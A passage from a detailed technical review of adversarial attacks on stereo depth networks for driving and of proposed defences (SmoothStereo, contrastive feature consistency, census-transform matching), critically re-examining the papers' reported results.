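SmoothStereoV2 keeps the regulariser and changes the network's activation functions, which a layer applies to each number it produces. Most stereo networks use ReLU, which leaves positive numbers unchanged and turns negative ones into zero. Sun and colleagues count 11 ReLU layers in AANet and 34 in Stereo R-CNN, the detector in their other experiments. ReLU's gradient is 1 for positive inputs and 0 for negative ones, so during training a unit with a negative input passes back no information about how its weights should change.

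They regard this as useful in normal training, where it stops the network from memorising irrelevant detail over hundreds of passes. A defence has only a few passes and a few hundred attacked images, and small differences near zero may be the trace of a perturbation. So they substitute functions with a gradual bend. One is SoftPlus:

$$\mathrm{SoftPlus}(z) = \frac{1}{\beta}\log\big(1 + e^{\beta z}\big), \qquad \text{with gradient } \frac{1}{1 + e^{-\beta z}}$$

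The constant β sets how sharply SoftPlus bends. For an input of −0.1, where ReLU has a gradient of 0, SoftPlus has a gradient of about 0.48 at β = 1 and 0.18 at β = 15. They also tried ELU, GELU and Swish, which differ mainly in how they treat negative inputs. None of these functions adds weights to the network, and they hardly change the running time, because convolutions take up most of it.

The best β depends on the strength of the attacks used in training. When Sun and colleagues fine-tuned AANet on weak perturbations (ε = 0.7), β = 1 did well, but with strong ones (ε = 10.2) it was the worst setting and β = 15 was the best. They explain that a small β retains more information about the perturbation, which helps when the perturbation is weak but moves the weights too far from their original values when it is strong.

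A simpler possibility is that SoftPlus works better the more closely it matches the ReLU it replaces. At an input of zero, ReLU gives 0, SoftPlus with β = 15 gives 0.05 and SoftPlus with β = 1 gives 0.69. Inserting β = 1 into a network trained with ReLU alters its features considerably before any defence begins, whereas β = 15 leaves them nearly unchanged. The best setting for strong training attacks is the one closest to ReLU, which slightly weakens the argument that smoothness itself helps.

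V2 uses the smooth functions only while adjusting the weights, and computes the perturbations on the original network with ReLU. Smooth functions might also have helped it find stronger perturbations, since that search depends on gradients too.

### Results for vehicle detection

The 2020 experiments use Stereo R-CNN, a network that draws 3D boxes around vehicles. It first finds a flat box for each vehicle in both images and estimates a rough 3D box from the edges of the flat ones. As Sun and colleagues explain in their talk slides, it then refines the distance by comparing raw pixels. It tries 50 distances 0.5 m apart, then 20 more 5 cm apart, and keeps the one at which the two views of the vehicle match best.

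A change of 2 brightness levels would hardly affect that last comparison, so most of the damage must come from the earlier steps. Consistent with this, the precision of the flat boxes falls from 99.28% to 53.01% under the strongest attack.

The main measure is average precision, roughly the share of the network's detections that are correct, averaged over stricter and looser cut-offs for reporting a vehicle. A detection counts as correct if the volume shared by the predicted and true boxes is at least 70% of the volume they cover together. KITTI divides vehicles into easy, moderate and hard cases. The budgets were 0.7 and 2, evidently on the scale from 0 to 255, which is about 0.003 and 0.008 on the scale from 0 to 1. Sun and colleagues compared SmoothStereo with direct adversarial training, in which the network trains on images attacked by the same method as the test images:

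| 3D detection precision | No defence | Direct adversarial training | SmoothStereo |
|---|---|---|---|
| Easy, clean images | 54.10% | – | – |
| Easy, FGSM, ε = 0.7 | 40.52% | 41.95% | 45.51% |
| Easy, FGSM, ε = 2 | 26.21% | 40.15% | 41.43% |
| Easy, PGD, ε = 0.7 | 22.52% | 27.47% | 24.88% |
| Easy, PGD, ε = 2 | 9.60% | 14.39% | 18.11% |
| Hard, clean images | 28.15% | – | – |
| Hard, FGSM, ε = 0.7 | 27.56% | 28.89% | 26.61% |
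| Hard, FGSM, ε = 2 | 16.81% | 24.42% | 23.79% |
| Hard, PGD, ε = 0.7 | 15.32% | 18.74% | 16.99% |
| Hard, PGD, ε = 2 | 6.23% | 9.32% | 9.43% |

A two-step PGD attack with a budget of 2 cut the precision on easy cases from 54.10% to 9.60%. Wong and colleagues used 40 steps against disparity networks, so an attack with more steps could probably reduce precision further.

SmoothStereo recovered part of the lost precision, reaching 18.11%, which is almost twice the undefended figure but only a third of the precision on clean images. In the full results, which also cover 2D boxes, orientation and the view from above, it beat direct adversarial training in 40 of 48 comparisons, and its average advantage was 1.3 percentage points. The advantage was smallest for 3D precision, at about half a point, and four of the eight comparisons it lost were on this measure. On hard cases under the weakest attack,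 the defended network scored 26.61%, below the undefended network's 27.56%.

Sun and colleagues call their defence's performance superior, and the results for 2D boxes support this fairly consistently. For 3D boxes, the results show little more than a tie except under the strongest attack. They report only one figure per setting, so readers can't tell how much the results would vary if the networks were retrained. They also don't report the defended network's precision on clean images, which is what matters on nearly every journey, or test the regulariser with individual terms removed. The small advantage could come from the straightening, the stability of the fused features or the different training attacks.

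Some of the figures can't be right as printed. Bird's-eye precision is computed from the same detections as 3D precision, but compares only the footprints of the boxes. If two boxes overlap by 70% in volume, their footprints must overlap by at least 70%, because a height mismatch can only reduce the volume overlap. At the same threshold, bird's-eye precision therefore can't be lower than 3D precision. It is higher on clean images (68.24% against 54.10%) but lower in every attacked case, defended or not. Under PGD with a budget of 2, for instance, it is 3.82% against 9.60%.

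The two sets of columns were most likely swapped in the attacked rows. Swapping them back restores the right order everywhere. The strongest attack would then have cut 3D precision on easy cases to 3.82% instead of 9.60%, and SmoothStereo would have raised it to 6.82% instead of 18.11%. SmoothStereo would compare slightly better with direct training, with an average 3D advantage of 1.4 points, but the defended detector would be nearly useless under that attack. The slides contain the same figures, so they don't show whether the columns were swapped.

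The orientation scores contain a smaller anomaly of the same sort. KITTI computes this score from the precision of the 2D boxes, discounting each detection for its error in direction, so the score can't validly exceed the precision. It does so in three of SmoothStereo's cells. One of these, with 74.83% for orientation against 72.64% for the boxes, is also the largest gain over direct training in the comparison. None of the rows for direct training has this problem.

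Sun and colleagues report that V2 improved on SmoothStereo in most detection tests, with the largest gains under PGD. In one of their images, the system trained with direct adversarial training misses a car and detects granite steps as another, while both of their methods find the car.

### Results for disparity

The 2022 article adds tests of average disparity error on AANet, the disparity network that had best resisted Wong and colleagues' attacks. Sun and colleagues attacked it with the inner half of their own method, which searches for the perturbation with the largest remainder, and compared this attack with FGSM and PGD. The largest of their five perturbation budgets was 10.2 brightness levels (0.04 on a scale from 0 to 1), twice Wong and colleagues' maximum.

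At that budget, their attack raised AANet's average error on KITTI 2015 from 11.17 to 88.55. They report this as 9.97% more than PGD and 419.35% more than FGSM, which implies errors of about 80.5 for PGD and 17 for FGSM. Their attack does not use the disparity error, yet it did slightly more damage than PGD, which maximises that error. The resulting difference in perceived distance is negligible, since either attack's error would make a car 20 m ahead appear less than 4 m away.

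The clean error of 11.17 pixels is strangely high, about twenty times the half-pixel average that other researchers found for AANet or similar networks on clean KITTI images. An AANet trained only on synthetic scenes would do worse than usual, but not this badly. Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2022) found in *Revisiting Domain Generalized Stereo Matching Networks from a Feature Consistency Perspective* that such a network gets 12.3% of KITTI pixels wrong by more than 3 pixels. Those pixels would have to be wrong by more than 80 pixels on average for the overall error to reach 11.

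A measurement mistake could explain the 11 pixels of error in every score. KITTI's files store a disparity of zero wherever the lidar got no reading. If the average includes those pixels, an accurate estimate of 15 pixels there counts as an error of 15. Sun and colleagues don't comment on the figure, so this is a guess. Whatever the cause, their errors are not comparable with those of other studies, and it is hard to judge how close a defended network comes to normal accuracy.

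It also complicates their main result for the defended AANet. Under FGSM attacks of various strengths, V2 usually left an average error above 20 after training with weak perturbations (ε = 0.7), and mostly below 15 after training with strong ones (ε = 10.2). Sun and colleagues conclude that the network learns more from strong perturbations.

But the undefended AANet had an error of only about 17 under the strongest FGSM attack. If the two sets of figures come from the same images, fine-tuning on weak perturbations made the network worse. Fine-tuning on strong perturbations did help, though by the paper's measure FGSM had done little harm to the undefended network.

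They report that PGD did serious harm, but that their methods performed consistently under both weak and strong PGD attacks, while direct adversarial training did worse under strong ones. For the best average result, they recommend training on perturbations of 10.2 levels, with Swish, ELU or SoftPlus at a β of 10 or 15. Wong and colleagues advise the opposite, building robustness from small perturbations. The two groups trained differently and measured different errors, so neither result refutes the other.

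All of these results depend on which network the test attacks targeted, because perturbations computed against a fine-tuned network can do far more damage to it than those computed before fine-tuning. Neither SmoothStereo paper reports computing new perturbations against the defended networks, and several signs suggest that none were computed.

The 2020 results list one set of attacked images, called "testing images", for both defences. The illustrations in both papers show a single attacked image followed by the results of different networks on it. In the AANet example, the original network and the V2 network receive the same perturbed pair. The 2022 article also states that the smooth functions are not used to generate adversarial images. Because a V2 network contains those functions, a perturbation computed with ReLU in their place is not an adaptive attack on it.

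If this reading is right, the defended figures apply to an attacker who prepared the perturbation before the defence existed and never updated it. The advantage over direct training would be especially uncertain for V2, because a network with different activation functions responds differently to an old perturbation, and that alone can lower the error without making a new attack any harder.

### Features that match at corresponding points

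Zhang and colleagues wanted stereo networks to work in places unlike their training data. They found that common networks produce inconsistent features for the two views of a point, even though the same layers process both images. When they trained networks on synthetic scenes and tested them on KITTI 2015, the cosine similarity of corresponding features was only 0.65 for PSMNet and 0.76 for AANet. The features were inconsistent even on the training scenes. Raw colours usually agree better between the two cameras, and a version of PSMNet that compared colours directly worked better on unfamiliar datasets than the original did.

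Their remedy is a contrastive loss, which rewards the network for making a feature similar to its true partner and dissimilar to others. For a point u in the left image with true disparity y(u), it is

$$\ell(u) = -\log \frac{\exp\big(F_L(u)\cdot F_R(u - y(u))/\tau\big)}{\sum_{n}\exp\big(F_L(u)\cdot F_n/\tau\big)}$$

The numerator contains the similarity of the corresponding points. The sum runs over features $F_n$ of points that do not match u. Of these points, 60 come from near the match in the right image and 6,000 from other image pairs. The constant τ, set to 0.07, makes the loss sensitive to small differences in similarity. Zhang and colleagues leave out points that only one camera can see, which have no match.

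Unlike SmoothStereo's distance, this loss uses the true disparity to compare corresponding points. It also rules out the useless solution that the margin was supposed to prevent, in which the network gives every point the same feature. In that case the fraction would be 1 in 6,060 and the loss about 8.7, whereas SmoothStereo's penalty would be zero.

With examples from the same image pair only, the loss cut the share of pixels where PSMNet was off by more than 3 pixels from 27.9% to 19.0%. Adding examples from other pairs lowered it further, to 12.7%. Features from earlier batches are usable only if the network that produces them changes slowly, so during training a slowly updated copy of the extractor processes the right images. After training, a single extractor processes both left and right images.

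A second loss helps the consistency carry over to new surroundings. Correlations between the channels of a feature map reflect the style of an image, such as its lighting and colour tone. Zhang and colleagues identify the correlations that differ most between the left and right views and train the network to suppress them. They also normalise each image by its own statistics instead of those of the training set. These are the results on KITTI 2015 for networks trained only on Scene Flow:

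| Network | Usual training: feature similarity, error | With both losses: feature similarity, error |
|---|---|---|
| PSMNet | 0.65, 27.9% | 0.98, 7.5% |
| GWCNet | 0.60, 22.7% | 0.97, 8.0% |
| GANet | 0.73, 11.7% | 0.98, 6.4% |
| DSMNet | 0.83, 6.5% | 0.99, 6.2% |

The gain for PSMNet is large, but it only brings the network level with semi-global matching, which had an error of 7.6% without any training. Higher similarity did not always mean fewer errors, since DSMNet, with a similarity of 0.83, made fewer than PSMNet, with 0.98. Asymmetric augmentation, a much simpler technique that alters the left and right training images in different ways, achieved most of the improvement on its own. When Zhang and colleagues used it, PSMNet's error fell to 6.3% without their losses and to 5.8% with them.

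The benefit was clearer in bad weather. On rainy scenes from another driving dataset, the two losses lowered PSMNet's error from 12.2% to 7.2%, and on foggy ones from 10.8% to 6.2%, with augmentation in both cases. After fine-tuning on all of KITTI, the D1 error on the official test was 2.32% with or without the losses.

Zhang and colleagues ran no adversarial attacks, and nobody else appears to have published a test of their loss against one. The loss might help because if the true match starts with a higher similarity and the alternatives with a lower one, an attacker has to change the similarities more before a wrong match wins. The result with asymmetric augmentation also suggests it would help, since that method too trains the network to tolerate differences between the two images.

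But the loss constrains the features only on the training images, and an attacker searches for nearby images where that constraint fails. A feature similarity of 0.98 on clean images may be no harder to destroy than one of 0.65, just as ordinary networks' high accuracy on clean road scenes does not protect them from attack.

Later losses of this kind also target other problems. *ITSA* (2022) trains stereo networks to produce features that are less sensitive to variations in the input, so that the networks don't rely on quirks of synthetic images. *RoSe* (2025) minimises the difference between a scene's features in clear weather and in bad weather, and does the same for its disparities. This is nearly the same as SmoothStereo's final penalty, with rain or fog in place of the perturbation. Neither paper lists resistance to attacks among its aims, and no one seems to have published an adversarial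 test of either method.

Researchers who attack stereo networks with printed patches haven't filled the gap. *DepthVanish* (2025) reports that stereo lacks effective defences. Liu and colleagues fine-tuned three networks on images containing their patches, without any consistency loss, and found strong protection against the patterns used in training but limited protection against new ones.

To combine the two approaches, one would compute the perturbation that most raises Zhang and colleagues' loss at corresponding points at each training step, then adjust the weights to lower that loss on the attacked pair. The true disparities stay valid because the perturbation doesn't move anything in the scene. The combined method might still fail in practice, as Liu and colleagues' training against attacks on feature matching mostly did. A convincing test would need adaptive attacks on the network's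 disparities as well as its features.

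## Perturbations that both cameras see alike, and matching by census transform

A mark painted on a wall looks much the same in both cameras' images, whereas most of the attacks described so far add noise to each image separately. Such noise could cause errors just by damaging the evidence for the right match. Cheng and colleagues tested this explanation with an attack that changes both views of a point by the same amount, which preserves that evidence. They also built a stereo network that compares the two images without learned features.

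### The same change at both points

The attacker computes one pattern P for the right image and copies it into the left image along the true disparities D:

$$I'_L(x,y) = I_L(x,y) + P\big(x - D(x,y),\,y\big), \qquad I'_R(x,y) = I_R(x,y) + P(x,y)$$

Suppose a point on a van is at column 600 in the left image and has a disparity of 20 pixels, so its match is at column 580 in the right image. The attack gives both points the same value, P(580, y), so the colour difference between them doesn't change. It skips the parts of the left image that the right camera can't see, and is otherwise ordinary 20-step PGD. Copying the pattern between image files requires the true disparities, but painting it on a real object doesn't.

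An attacker who can change the two images separately could also use any of these patterns, so the constraint can only weaken the worst possible attack. The pattern might even help the network, because it appears in both images at the right shift and so gives texture to a blank wall. Some indoor depth cameras project infrared dots onto their surroundings for this reason. Cheng and colleagues therefore argue that any such pattern should improve the performance of a network that has really learned to match.

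The pattern can still matter when both images change equally. Such changes can't make the true match look worse, but they can make false matches look better, for instance by painting identical stripes along a wall. At a budget of 0.03, two unrelated points that differ by 15 brightness levels can be made identical. On a richly textured surface, however, the true match should still look best, so large errors there would be hard to excuse.

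They attacked PSMNet and two newer networks, GANet, which has special layers for spreading matching costs across the image, and LEAStereo, whose layout came from an automated search:

| Average disparity error on KITTI 2015, in pixels | Clean images | Equal changes, ε = 0.03 | Equal changes, ε = 0.06 | Separate changes, ε = 0.03 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PSMNet | 0.28 | 29.05 | 84.04 | 91.08 |
| GANet | 0.25 | 3.93 | 9.75 | 23.75 |
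| LEAStereo | 0.37 | 4.02 | 11.38 | 14.71 |

As expected, equal changes to both images did less damage than separate ones, but they still made the disparity estimates worse. If PSMNet overestimates the disparity of a car 20 m ahead by 29 pixels, the car appears at 8 m. GANet and LEAStereo had smaller average errors, but both were off by more than 3 pixels at about 30% of pixels and by more than 1 pixel at about 71%.

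### Points without a partner

PSMNet's 29 pixels probably include damage from changes that only one camera sees. Parts of the right image show background that an object hides from the left camera. The main attack could put anything there, including convincing false matches for points nearby. Cheng and colleagues also ran a stricter version that leaves those parts alone. These are the shares of pixels wrong by more than 3 pixels at a budget of 0.03:

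| Network | KITTI 2015, main attack | KITTI 2015, stricter attack | Scene Flow, main attack | Scene Flow, stricter attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PSMNet | 54.80% | 5.12% | 30.75% | 30.76% |
| GANet | 29.94% | 5.92% | 36.10% | 42.03% |
| LEAStereo | 29.09% | 7.61% | 33.82% | 31.16% |

On KITTI, the stricter rule cut PSMNet's share of wrong pixels by nine tenths and its average error from 29.05 pixels to 1.29. Cheng and colleagues describe the two sets of results as consistent. The main comparison is consistent, since their own network does best both times, but the amount of damage is not.

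Gaps in KITTI's lidar data are a likelier cause of this drop than hidden background, which takes up too little of a road scene to explain it. The same rule also made no consistent difference on Scene Flow. The attack can copy its pattern into the left image only where it has a disparity, and KITTI provides one only where the lidar got a reading. Cheng and colleagues don't explain how they treated the other pixels. If the main attack changed the right image everywhere but the left image only at measured points, many of its changes broke the consistency it was meant to preserve. If the stricter attack changed only measured points, it left much of the scene untouched, and its results understate what paint could do.

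Scene Flow has neither problem, because its computer-generated scenes come with a disparity for every pixel. On this dataset, the stricter attack still caused wrong estimates for 31% to 42% of pixels, compared with 3% to 5% on clean images. The central claim therefore still holds that a pattern can make the estimate wrong for a third of a scene while leaving corresponding points exactly as similar as before. However, the KITTI averages in the first table are poor evidence of how much damage such a pattern does on a road.

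In GANet's Scene Flow results, the stricter version of the attack did more damage than the main one, even though the main version could have used any pattern available to the stricter one. The main search evidently missed more damaging patterns. Because twenty steps of PGD do not find the worst case, the error figures here are best read as minimums.

The plainest demonstration uses an artificial scene, in which Cheng and colleagues placed a square of white noise on a uniform background and shifted it by a known amount between the two images. Every small window of white noise is distinctive, so matching should be very easy. They then made the same changes to the square in both images and left the background alone. At a disparity of 20 pixels, PSMNet's average error rose from 1.89 pixels to 78.85, but at 100 pixels it rose only from 0.45 to 3.29. LEAStereo's error stayed near 1 pixel at disparities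 of 60 and 100 but jumped from 0.33 to 98.23 at 140. The images gave equally good evidence for matching at every disparity, so missing evidence can't explain these failures. A pattern made for one disparity kept some of its effect when shifted to others, so an attacker would not need to know the exact distance in advance.

### Patches pasted into road scenes

To get closer to a real road, Cheng and colleagues chose ten KITTI scenes with fairly flat surfaces and confined the changes to a 40-by-40-pixel square that kept the disparities of the surface beneath it. They used 100 steps with a budget of 0.03 and counted errors over the whole image. The share of pixels wrong by more than 3 pixels rose from 0.21% to 4.46% for PSMNet, from 0.12% to 9.09% for GANet and from 0.69% to 6.18% for LEAStereo. The square covers less than 2% of the image, so at least in GANet's case the errors almost certainly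 spread well beyond it.

They present this as evidence that the attack could be carried out physically. It offers some support, but the test was synthetic. They edited the image files, computed a new patch for every scene and network, and took no photographs. The small budget would also be hard to meet in practice, because a printer would have to reproduce the wall's colours to within 8 brightness levels. Visible patches don't have that restriction, and *DepthVanish* describes physical tests of one.

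Adversarial fine-tuning on image-wide noise made the networks less accurate under the patch attack. Afterwards, PSMNet got 8.59% of pixels wrong, GANet 11.98% and LEAStereo 11.72%. Part of the increase comes from higher errors on clean images, but the patches also added more errors than they had before the training.

### Comparing order instead of brightness

The defence is based on the idea that attacks on learned features make the network compute different features for the two views of a point. Cheng and colleagues therefore replaced the learned features in the matching step with the census transform, a method from the 1990s. Zabih and Woodfill introduced it in *Non-parametric Local Transforms for Computing Visual Correspondence*, where they proposed matching by the relative order of nearby brightness values instead of the values themselves. "Non-parametric" here means that the method has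 no weights to learn.

The transform compares each pixel with its neighbours in a small window and writes 1 for every neighbour that is at least as bright and 0 for every one that is darker. Cheng and colleagues give this example, with the central pixel at 64:

$$\begin{pmatrix}124 & 74 & 32\\ 124 & \mathbf{64} & 18\\ 157 & 116 & 84\end{pmatrix} \;\longrightarrow\; \begin{pmatrix}1 & 1 & 0\\ 1 & \cdot & 0\\ 1 & 1 & 1\end{pmatrix}$$

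The code, read row by row, is 11010111. The matching cost of a candidate is the number of places where the two codes differ (the Hamming distance), divided by the number of pixels in the window. A candidate with the code 01011011 differs in three places, so its matching cost is 3/9, or 0.33. If the right camera records the same spot at half the brightness, the pixel values keep the same order and the matching cost is 0, whereas subtracting raw brightness would show a large mismatch.

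Engineers have valued the census transform because the cameras on a car often record different brightness. Cheng and colleagues support their choice by citing *Evaluation of Stereo Matching Costs on Images with Radiometric Differences*, in which Hirschmüller and Scharstein compared census with many other matching costs under controlled changes of exposure and lighting.

The same property limits an attacker. Let u be the central pixel and v a neighbour that is brighter by more than 2ε. At worst, the attacker darkens v by ε and brightens u by ε:

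$$I'(v) - I'(u) \;\ge\; \big(I(v) - \varepsilon\big) - \big(I(u) + \varepsilon\big) \;=\; I(v) - I(u) - 2\varepsilon \;>\; 0$$

So v remains brighter and its digit remains 1. The same argument with the two pixels swapped proves the case where v is darker. The transform works on grey values, each of which is a weighted average of three colour values, so a grey value can also change by at most ε.

At a budget of 0.03, 2ε is about 15 levels, so in the example the attacker can flip only the digit for the neighbour at 74, the only one close enough to 64. At 0.06, 2ε is about 31 levels, and the attacker can also flip the digit for the neighbour at 84, but not the one for the neighbour at 32, which differs from 64 by 32 levels. On smooth asphalt, where neighbours may differ by only a level or two, the attacker can flip nearly every digit. The guarantee also applies only to single comparisons, not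 directly to the final disparity.

If an attack changes both images equally, corresponding windows that were identical before it stay identical, because any digit that flips in one also flips in the other. The true match keeps a matching cost of zero, so the attacker can gain only by lowering the matching cost of false matches.

### The learned parts that remain

A single 3 by 3 code matches far too many places, so the network uses nine window sizes, from 3 to 11 pixels across, and stores nine costs for each pixel and candidate disparity. Learned layers then shrink this table to a third of its size in each direction and refine it with three-dimensional convolutions, much as in PSMNet. Finally, the network estimates each pixel's disparity with the usual probability-weighted average of the candidates.

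Order codes are of little use on blank walls, on reflections and in areas that only one camera can see. For these places, Cheng and colleagues added a context branch, a small learned network that processes only the left image and attaches the same features to every candidate disparity at a pixel. These features can mark a region as probably sky or probably car, but the branch can't compare the left and right images. The whole network has 2.7 million weights with the branch and 1.9 million without it, compared with 3.5 million for PSMNet.

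### When the gradient disappears

A comparison outputs 0 or 1, and a tiny change in brightness rarely changes the output, so the gradient is zero almost everywhere. Against the version without a context branch, PGD would never leave its starting point. The network would score perfectly in the test even if a different method could easily fool it. This problem, called gradient masking, has made many published defences look stronger than they were.

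Cheng and colleagues recognised the problem and attacked through it. For the attack, they replaced each comparison of two brightness values a and b with a sigmoid, a smooth curve that rises from 0 to 1:

$$[\,a \ge b\,] \;\approx\; \frac{1}{1 + e^{-C(a-b)}}, \qquad C = 10^5$$

(The printed formula has C outside the sigmoid, but they explain that it multiplies the inputs.) On Scene Flow, 3.28% of pixels were wrong by more than 3 pixels before the attack. An attack with a budget of 0.03 raised that to 6.71% without the sigmoid and 25.67% with it.

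The curve is probably still too steep for a fair test. On a scale from 0 to 1, a difference of one brightness level is about 0.004, and multiplying it by 100,000 gives 392. The gradient of the sigmoid there is smaller than $10^{-160}$, which the single-precision arithmetic usual in neural networks rounds to zero. Only pairs of pixels within about a third of a level of each other pass any gradient on. In the example above, an attacker with a budget of 0.03 could flip the comparison between 74 and 64, but PGD would get no gradient from that comparison.

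A better-known remedy uses the exact comparison to compute the output and a smooth curve only to compute the gradient. Cheng and colleagues rejected it because the sigmoid's gradient vanishes when its output is exactly 0 or 1. A much gentler curve, evaluated on the brightness values themselves, would avoid that. A gradient-free search, like the one Liu and colleagues used to find patch patterns, would be another useful check. Until someone runs such tests, the census network's results under attack are provisional.

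### Resistance with and without adversarial training

With that reservation, the average errors on KITTI 2015 were:

| Average disparity error, in pixels | Clean images | Equal changes, ε = 0.03 | Equal changes, ε = 0.06 | Separate changes, ε = 0.03 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Census network | 0.36 | 0.88 | 1.16 | 1.81 |
| Census network without context branch | 0.38 | 1.13 | 1.43 | 2.36 |
| PSMNet, adversarially trained | 0.46 | 0.70 | 1.02 | 1.06 |
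| GANet, adversarially trained | 0.42 | 0.65 | 0.98 | 1.05 |
| LEAStereo, adversarially trained | 0.51 | 0.81 | 1.23 | 1.30 |
| Census network, adversarially trained | 0.41 | 0.61 | 0.69 | 0.88 |

The census network did far better than the undefended networks, whose errors were at least 3.93 pixels even under the weakest of these attacks. An error of 0.88 pixels changes the estimated distance to a car 20 m ahead by less than a metre, but to a car 60 m ahead by 7 to 9 m.

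PSMNet and GANet with adversarial training had slightly lower errors under every attack than the census network without it. The census network did better on clean images, where it got 3.61% of pixels wrong by more than 1 pixel, compared with 6% to 10% for the adversarially trained networks. Combining the two defences gave the lowest errors under attack in the table, by a narrow margin at 0.03 and a clearer one at 0.06.

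The pasted patches raised the census network's share of badly wrong pixels only from 0.46% to 0.85%. This is its most impressive result, since every other network tested, trained or not, ended above 4%.

Its results on Scene Flow were much weaker. Under the stricter attack at 0.03, it got 29.56% of pixels wrong by more than 3 pixels, only slightly fewer than PSMNet (30.76%) or LEAStereo (31.16%), and its average error of 11.70 pixels was higher than LEAStereo's 9.32. It still had an advantage at the one-pixel threshold and at the larger budget. Cheng and colleagues call their models "much more robust" on this dataset, which somewhat overstates the results.

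The steep sigmoid might explain why the defence looks so much better on KITTI. Computer-generated images contain no camera noise, so more neighbouring pixels have exactly the same brightness, and the sigmoid gives the attack a usable gradient at those ties. In real photographs, noise breaks the ties and hides the gradient. This explanation is untested, and the sparse disparities on KITTI could also be responsible. If the explanation is right, some of the apparent robustness on road scenes is gradient masking.

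### Which part of the design helps

Cheng and colleagues tested several variants on KITTI 2015 with equal changes and a budget of 0.03:

| How the network compares the two images | Wrong by more than 3 pixels under attack |
|---|---|
| Learned features, stacked | 15.23% |
| Absolute brightness differences, several window sizes | 18.20% |
| Census, one window of 11 pixels | 7.22% |
| Census, nine windows, no context branch | 2.46% |
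| Census, nine windows, with context branch | 3.75% |

Replacing learned features with census codes cut the error by three quarters. But even the variant with learned features was much more robust than PSMNet, which had an error of 54.80% under the same attack. Other differences between the two networks must account for most of PSMNet's disadvantage.

The absolute-difference variant in the second row did worst of all, even though it uses no learned features and equal changes to corresponding points leave the difference between them unchanged. So the network's protection doesn't come from removing learned features. Cheng and colleagues attribute it to the census comparison having no usable gradient. That would be worrying, because it would mean the defence is gradient masking rather than robustness. The 2ε rule is a sounder reason to expect some real protection, but the ablation can't distinguish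 between the two explanations.

They also conclude that the context branch does not reduce robustness, even though an attacker can compute gradients through it. They suggest that an attack on both parts has to mislead the matching and the context in the same direction. The results are mixed. On KITTI, the branch lowered the average error under attack but raised the share of large errors from 2.46% to 3.75%. On the square of white noise at a disparity of 140 pixels, the attack raised the error from 0.37 to 9.47 pixels with the branch and had no effect without it. The resistance without the branch is probably genuine, because neighbouring pixels in white noise usually differ by far more than 2ε.

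### Road scenes the networks had not seen

The KITTI 2015 attack tests used the benchmark's training pairs, and Cheng and colleagues had fine-tuned the census network on 140 of these. To save memory, they also attacked only the central 240 by 384 pixels, about a fifth of each image. A separate test on KITTI 2012, which none of the listed networks had trained on, is more telling. These are the shares of pixels wrong by more than 3 pixels, with equal changes at 0.03:

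| Network | KITTI 2015, clean | KITTI 2015, attacked | KITTI 2012, clean | KITTI 2012, attacked |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PSMNet, adversarially trained | 0.66% | 1.40% | 3.03% | 6.72% |
| GANet, adversarially trained | 0.63% | 1.40% | 3.03% | 7.75% |
| LEAStereo, adversarially trained | 0.99% | 2.34% | 3.56% | 8.60% |
| Census network | 0.27% | 3.75% | 1.00% | 7.29% |
| Census network, adversarially trained | 0.52% | 1.39% | 1.73% | 4.14% |

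The error of adversarially trained PSMNet under attack rose almost fivefold on the new scenes. Cheng and colleagues take this as evidence that the robustness from adversarial training transfers poorly to other datasets. The robustness certainly shrinks, even though the two editions of KITTI are similar. We can't tell how much remains, because they don't report results for the undefended networks on KITTI 2012, and some of the rise comes from the change of dataset itself, which also raised the errors on unattacked images.

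At the smaller budget, the attack raised the error of the census network on its own by 6.3 percentage points to 7.29%, and PSMNet's by only 3.7 points to 6.72%. At the larger budget, the census network had the lower error, 10.50% against 12.28%. Combining the two defences gave clearly the lowest error at both budgets, so they seem to complement each other here.

The design has a firmer advantage without an attack. After training on Scene Flow alone, the census network had disparity errors of more than 3 pixels at 6.31% of KITTI 2015 pixels, compared with 10.48% for GANet, 13.90% for LEAStereo and 31.55% for PSMNet. The census transform compares brightness by a fixed rule, so it can't pick up the peculiarities of synthetic images. Zhang and colleagues later reached similar accuracy with learned features by training them to stay consistent between the two views.

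### The price in ordinary accuracy

On KITTI's official 2015 test, which uses unseen images, the census network had a D1 error of 2.39%. PSMNet had 2.32%, GANet 1.81% and LEAStereo 1.65%. On foreground objects, mainly vehicles, it had 4.16% against LEAStereo's 2.91%. (Cheng and colleagues list a foreground error of 1.48% for GANet, but KITTI gives that as the error on the background for entries that use GANet's disparities, and 3.46% as the foreground error.)

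They call these results competitive. In *Towards Adversarially Robust and Domain Generalizable Stereo Matching*, the 2021 version of the same work, Cheng, Healey and Wu more plainly called them slightly worse than the best. They noted that they had fine-tuned on only 140 images and done little tuning, so the gap might narrow. It has since widened, because the leading networks now have errors below 1.4%. However, the census codes don't depend on this particular set of later layers, so a stronger design could use them too.

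### Inside the aggregation layers

Cheng's doctoral thesis, *Towards Robust, Generalizable, and Explainable Stereo Matching for Autonomous Driving* (2023), addresses two further parts of a stereo network. The first is the final distribution of probabilities over disparities, which most networks produce for the left image only. Cheng replaced it with a volume of densities, an idea from neural radiance fields, which represent a scene as a translucent fog that software can render from any direction. From this volume the network computes disparities for both cameras and marks the areas that each camera can't see. It can also train without lidar, by rebuilding the left image from the colours of the right one and comparing the result with the real left image. Its accuracy was comparable to or better than that of networks designed for such training.

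A second disparity map could help expose an attack, because a false match found from the left image often disagrees with the one found from the right. Cheng's experiments with the new representation cover accuracy and hidden areas, but not attack detection.

The other part is cost aggregation, whose layers hold a list of numbers for each pixel and candidate disparity. Nobody can interpret these lists directly, so Cheng fitted a weighted sum that turns each list into a single score, choosing the weights so that the resulting distribution over disparities predicts the network's final disparity as closely as possible. Doing this for each layer shows how a pixel's distribution changes from the raw costs to the output.

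Cheng used the method to compare a network before and after a patch attack and found that the patch hardly affected the difference between the left and right features. If the features still agree while the output is wrong, the error must arise, or at least become large, during aggregation. This evidence comes from examples rather than a whole dataset, but it fits the poor result for absolute brightness differences, where equal changes also left the true match intact. It is also consistent with Liu and colleagues' finding that attacks on later stages usually do more damage.

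The census defence is based on the idea that attacks work by driving the features of corresponding points apart. Berger and colleagues did measure this loss of agreement, but they used separate noise for each camera. A patch that looks alike to both cameras fits this idea less well, and can apparently do its harm later in the network. The census network still relies on learned aggregation layers, so replacing the features leaves that weakness in place.

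## Printed patches that hide objects from stereo cameras

The patches that Cheng and colleagues added to road scenes were purely digital, and each scene needed its own. Two studies from June 2025 put printed patches in front of real cameras. They are *DepthVanish*, which appeared at the machine-learning conference NeurIPS later that year, and a study by Liu and colleagues, who call their method PatchHunter. The two groups worked quite differently, but both arrived at patches with a structure that repeats at regular intervals.

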